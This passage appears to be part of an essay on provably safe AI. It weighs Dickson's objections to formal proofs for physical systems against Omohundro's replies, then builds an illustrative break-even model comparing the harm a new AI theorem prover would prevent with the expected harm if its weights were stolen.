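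Living things are much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that it is unlikely anyone will prove a new virus harmless any time soon. Even a good model would need starting data, and Google scientists' map of one-millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

He also points out that a proof about a machine is useful to a buyer only if the buyer's machine matches the one in the proof. Checking that could mean taking the machine apart, which customers of an online service can't do.

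Steve Omohundro replied that Dickson was criticizing a more ambitious plan than the one Omohundro and Max Tegmark had proposed. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse to make any sequence that a responsible authority had not signed, so it would not have to predict what a sequence will do to a human body. The proof would then cover only the signature check and the protection against tampering. The reply is strong because engineers already know how to specify a signature check. But someone at the authority still has to judge which sequences are dangerous, without a proof.

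Omohundro also noted that engineers build reliable bridges from formulas and tables, and that a computer could prove a design follows the rules. Another reader objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still build in a weakness. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries and said this was why people need better models.

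Another reply was that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to limit the probability of harm, not reduce it to zero. Dickson answered that a 1% chance of making a pathogen is little comfort when people will deliberately try to make one. He also suspected that proving even a weak limit would take nearly as much modelling as proving a strong one. He seems right about attackers, but a limit of one in 10,000 could be very valuable for accidents, which are a large concern for operators of dams and grids.

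One reader drew a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. Proving that outsiders cannot take over a program requires a description of that program, while proving that it will never damage anything else requires a description of everything it might touch, including an old database server with a flaw that nobody has found yet. HACMS produced the first kind of proof, which is also what a grid controller would need to be verified as resistant to intruders. A proof that a general AI assistant is harmless would be the second kind.

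Many useful systems fall in between, such as ACAS X, which warns aircraft of possible collisions and has a formal proof. The proof covers a simplified version of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly and do not break down. The engineers used simulations to study some of what the proof leaves out. A safety certificate for a power grid will probably be similar.

Progress since 2024 has settled only part of the argument. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to match a mathematician with a doctorate at proving theorems by 2026, and the best provers have gone well beyond that. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would soon supply the models and measurements needed for physical systems. Success in pure mathematics requires neither. An owner should therefore count close to the full benefit for software and be much more cautious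 about physical systems.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how the benefit and the risk of theft compare:

net benefit = B × s × (L − D) − p × U × L

- B is the harm that proofs would prevent in a year if every suitable system had them.
- s is the share of those systems that actually get them.
- L is the number of years until everyone has an equivalent prover.
- D is the time, in years, before defenders have verified systems in use.
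- p is the chance that someone steals the prover at the outset.
- U is the extra harm that a thief could then cause in a year.

B and U measure only what the prover adds beyond free provers. The numbers below are invented, and the unit of harm could be a million pounds. B is 100 and U is 300, so a thief with the prover does three times as much harm as full use of the proofs would prevent. Defenders need three months, so D is 0.25.

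| Chance of theft | Lead over free provers | Harm prevented if every system is verified | Expected harm from theft | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| 5% | 1 year | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| 20% | 4 months | 8.3 | 20 | No share is enough |

In the first case, the expected harm from theft is 0.2 × 300 = 60. Verifying every system would prevent 75, so defenders must verify 60/75, or 80%, of them to break even. That is a very demanding target. Defenders have to deploy their proofs system by system and have nothing in use for the first three months, while a thief needs only one copy of the prover and can start on the first day.

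Reducing the chance of theft to 5% lowers the required share to 20%, because the two are proportional. An owner who doubts that many companies will use the proofs can therefore compensate with better security.

With a lead of four months, defenders benefit for only one month before everyone else has an equivalent prover, while a thief benefits for all four. Even if defenders verify every system, they prevent less harm than the thief is expected to cause. At a 20% chance of theft, full verification breaks even only if the lead is at least seven and a half months. If the rough estimate of a seven-month lead over open-weight provers is typical, a new prover could fall just short of breaking even.

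An average of zero can also hide a large risk. If defenders verify exactly 80% of systems, there is a four-in-five chance that no theft occurs and the world gains 60, and a one-in-five chance that a theft occurs and the world loses 240.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The calculation leaves out several things that could matter more than its numbers. Each row below changes one assumption in the first case.

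| Change | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| The thief also needs three months to get started | 60% |
| Defenders keep their head start after others catch up | 60% |
| Verified systems also resist the thief | 50% |
| A theft also causes a permanent loss of 100 | No share is enough |
| Proofs can prevent only a fifth of the harm | No share is enough |

A thief needs time to find enough computing power, choose targets and turn flaws into working attacks. But he doesn't have to write a specification, persuade a hospital to install an update or wait for a regulator, so a well-prepared group would probably need less than three months. If the thief and the defenders take equally long, the break-even share stays at 60% even when the lead is only four months. The discouraging result for short leads therefore depends on the thief being faster.

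The formula also treats the benefit as if it ended on the day everyone gets an equivalent prover, although certificates are still valid after that. Without the new prover, defenders would wait a year for an equivalent and then need another three months to deploy it. With the new one, they have protection from the third month instead of the fifteenth, which is a full extra year. A thief may keep a head start in the same way, so these first two corrections do not add up. Counting both head starts in full gives a simple rule:

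share needed = p × U ÷ B

This is again 60%, regardless of the lead. The benefit could be larger than this rule implies, because the last three months of extra protection come when every attacker has the new prover. It could also be smaller, because engineers change their software and then need new proofs.

The original formula also assumes that the thief does the same harm no matter how many systems defenders verify. If his harm instead falls in proportion as verified systems come into use, each certificate reduces the harm from both ordinary attackers and the thief, and the required share falls to 50%. But a thief who can choose his targets will turn to unverified systems, and there may be enough of those for him to do just as much harm.

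Some harm, such as the exposure of old encrypted messages, doesn't stop when others catch up. A permanent loss of 100 adds 20 to the expected loss from theft, bringing the total to 80, which is more than full verification can prevent. If the permanent loss were 10,000, the chance of theft would have to be below about 0.7% for the guarantees to outweigh the risk, even if defenders verified everything. With losses that large, the decision depends almost entirely on the probability of the worst outcome, which can't be estimated from an invented average.

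The last row follows from Dickson's Mars example. If proofs can address only a fifth of the harm, because the rest comes from hardware, people and weather, then B is 20 and full verification prevents 15. That breaks even only if the chance of theft is 5% or less. An owner who justifies a prover by the total cost of blackouts, without asking how many a proof could have prevented, will greatly overstate its value.

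The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose there are 100 operators, and 80 of them use the proofs. Those 80 gain 60 between them, or 0.75 each. If the thief attacks only the other 20, they lose an expected 60, or 3 each. The total gain equals the total expected loss, but each operator without proofs loses four times as much as each operator with proofs gains. The operators without proofs are likely to be small hospitals and volunteer software projects that could not afford the work, and they had no say in whether to build the prover.

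The balance is even more favourable for the owner, because customers pay it for proofs while the thief's victims bear the damage. Fisher and colleagues note that software companies have traditionally not been responsible for flaws in their code, and that verification might become a good investment if they were. Similarly, a prover's owner would have a stronger reason to protect its weights if it had to pay for part of the harm after a theft. The owner could also offer free proofs to the operators least able to pay, which would help verify more of the systems that would otherwise be the thief's easiest targets.

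### Where the main positions differ

People who agree about all of this can still recommend different things, because they have different numbers in mind.

| Position | What its supporters dispute | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the prover first | The chance of theft (p) | Better security arrives before the lead runs out |
| Give it to defenders early | The delay (D) and the share verified (s) | Lack of access is what holds defenders back |
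| Open it to everyone | The thief's extra harm (U) | Attackers gain little beyond what free provers offer |
| Do not build it | The harm prevented (B) and the worst case of U | Proofs reach too little, or a theft could be catastrophic |

One position is that the owner should improve security before training the prover. Suppose this takes six months and lowers the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. Rivals keep working, so the lead shrinks to six months. By the original formula, verifying half the systems gives a net benefit of 5, compared with a loss of 22.5 if the owner builds at once. If defenders verify everything, waiting is still slightly better, with a net benefit of 17.5 compared with 15. But if the security work takes nine months, the lead runs out before defenders have deployed anything. The case for waiting is therefore strong when the owner can improve security quickly, and it weakens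 with each month of delay.

**Early access for defenders helps much more if it also brings in more defenders.** If defenders could use the proofs on the first day, the share of systems that must be verified to break even would fall only from 80% to 60%. Cutting the delay to one month and raising the share of verified systems from 50% to 90% turns a loss of 22.5 into a gain of 22.5. Early access need not make theft much more likely if defenders submit theorems to the owner's computers, because they never hold the weights. Theft would become much more likely if hundreds of companies each got their own copy.

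HACMS gives some reason to doubt that access is the main obstacle. Boeing's engineers had the tools and expert help, but they still had to split the helicopter's software into compartments. Even with a prover, people would still have to decide where the compartments should go and persuade a manufacturer to ship the result.

**Publishing the weights** makes theft certain in the formula, so the expected harm rises to 300, while full verification still prevents only 75. Supporters of open release must therefore think that U is far below 300. They may be right if a free prover is nearly as good, but B would then be small too, because defenders could also use the free prover. Omohundro's argument that proofs favour defenders over attackers would support open release more directly if it held for the software now in use, most of which is unverified.

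**Not building the prover** has a net benefit of zero, which is better than building it whenever defenders fall short of the break-even share. This position appeals to people who accept Dickson's limits and expect little benefit, and to people who expect a large benefit but fear one irreversible disaster. Successful certificates for real power grids might change the first group's minds, while the second group would want proof that nobody could take the weights.

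Omohundro thinks the safest world would be one without advanced AI, followed by one with a long pause, and then one in which only a few closely regulated government laboratories had it. He believes it is too late for any of these, so he wants detailed plans for provably safe infrastructure to be ready when people demand it.

The decision is easier for a company whose general-purpose model already proves theorems as well as a specialised prover would, because using it for safety proofs adds almost nothing to U. Even a small share of verified systems would then be worth having, provided that the proofs cost less than the harm they prevent. The break-even calculation matters most to a developer who would be creating a new and unusually capable prover, and that developer can do more about the chance of theft than about any other number in the calculation.
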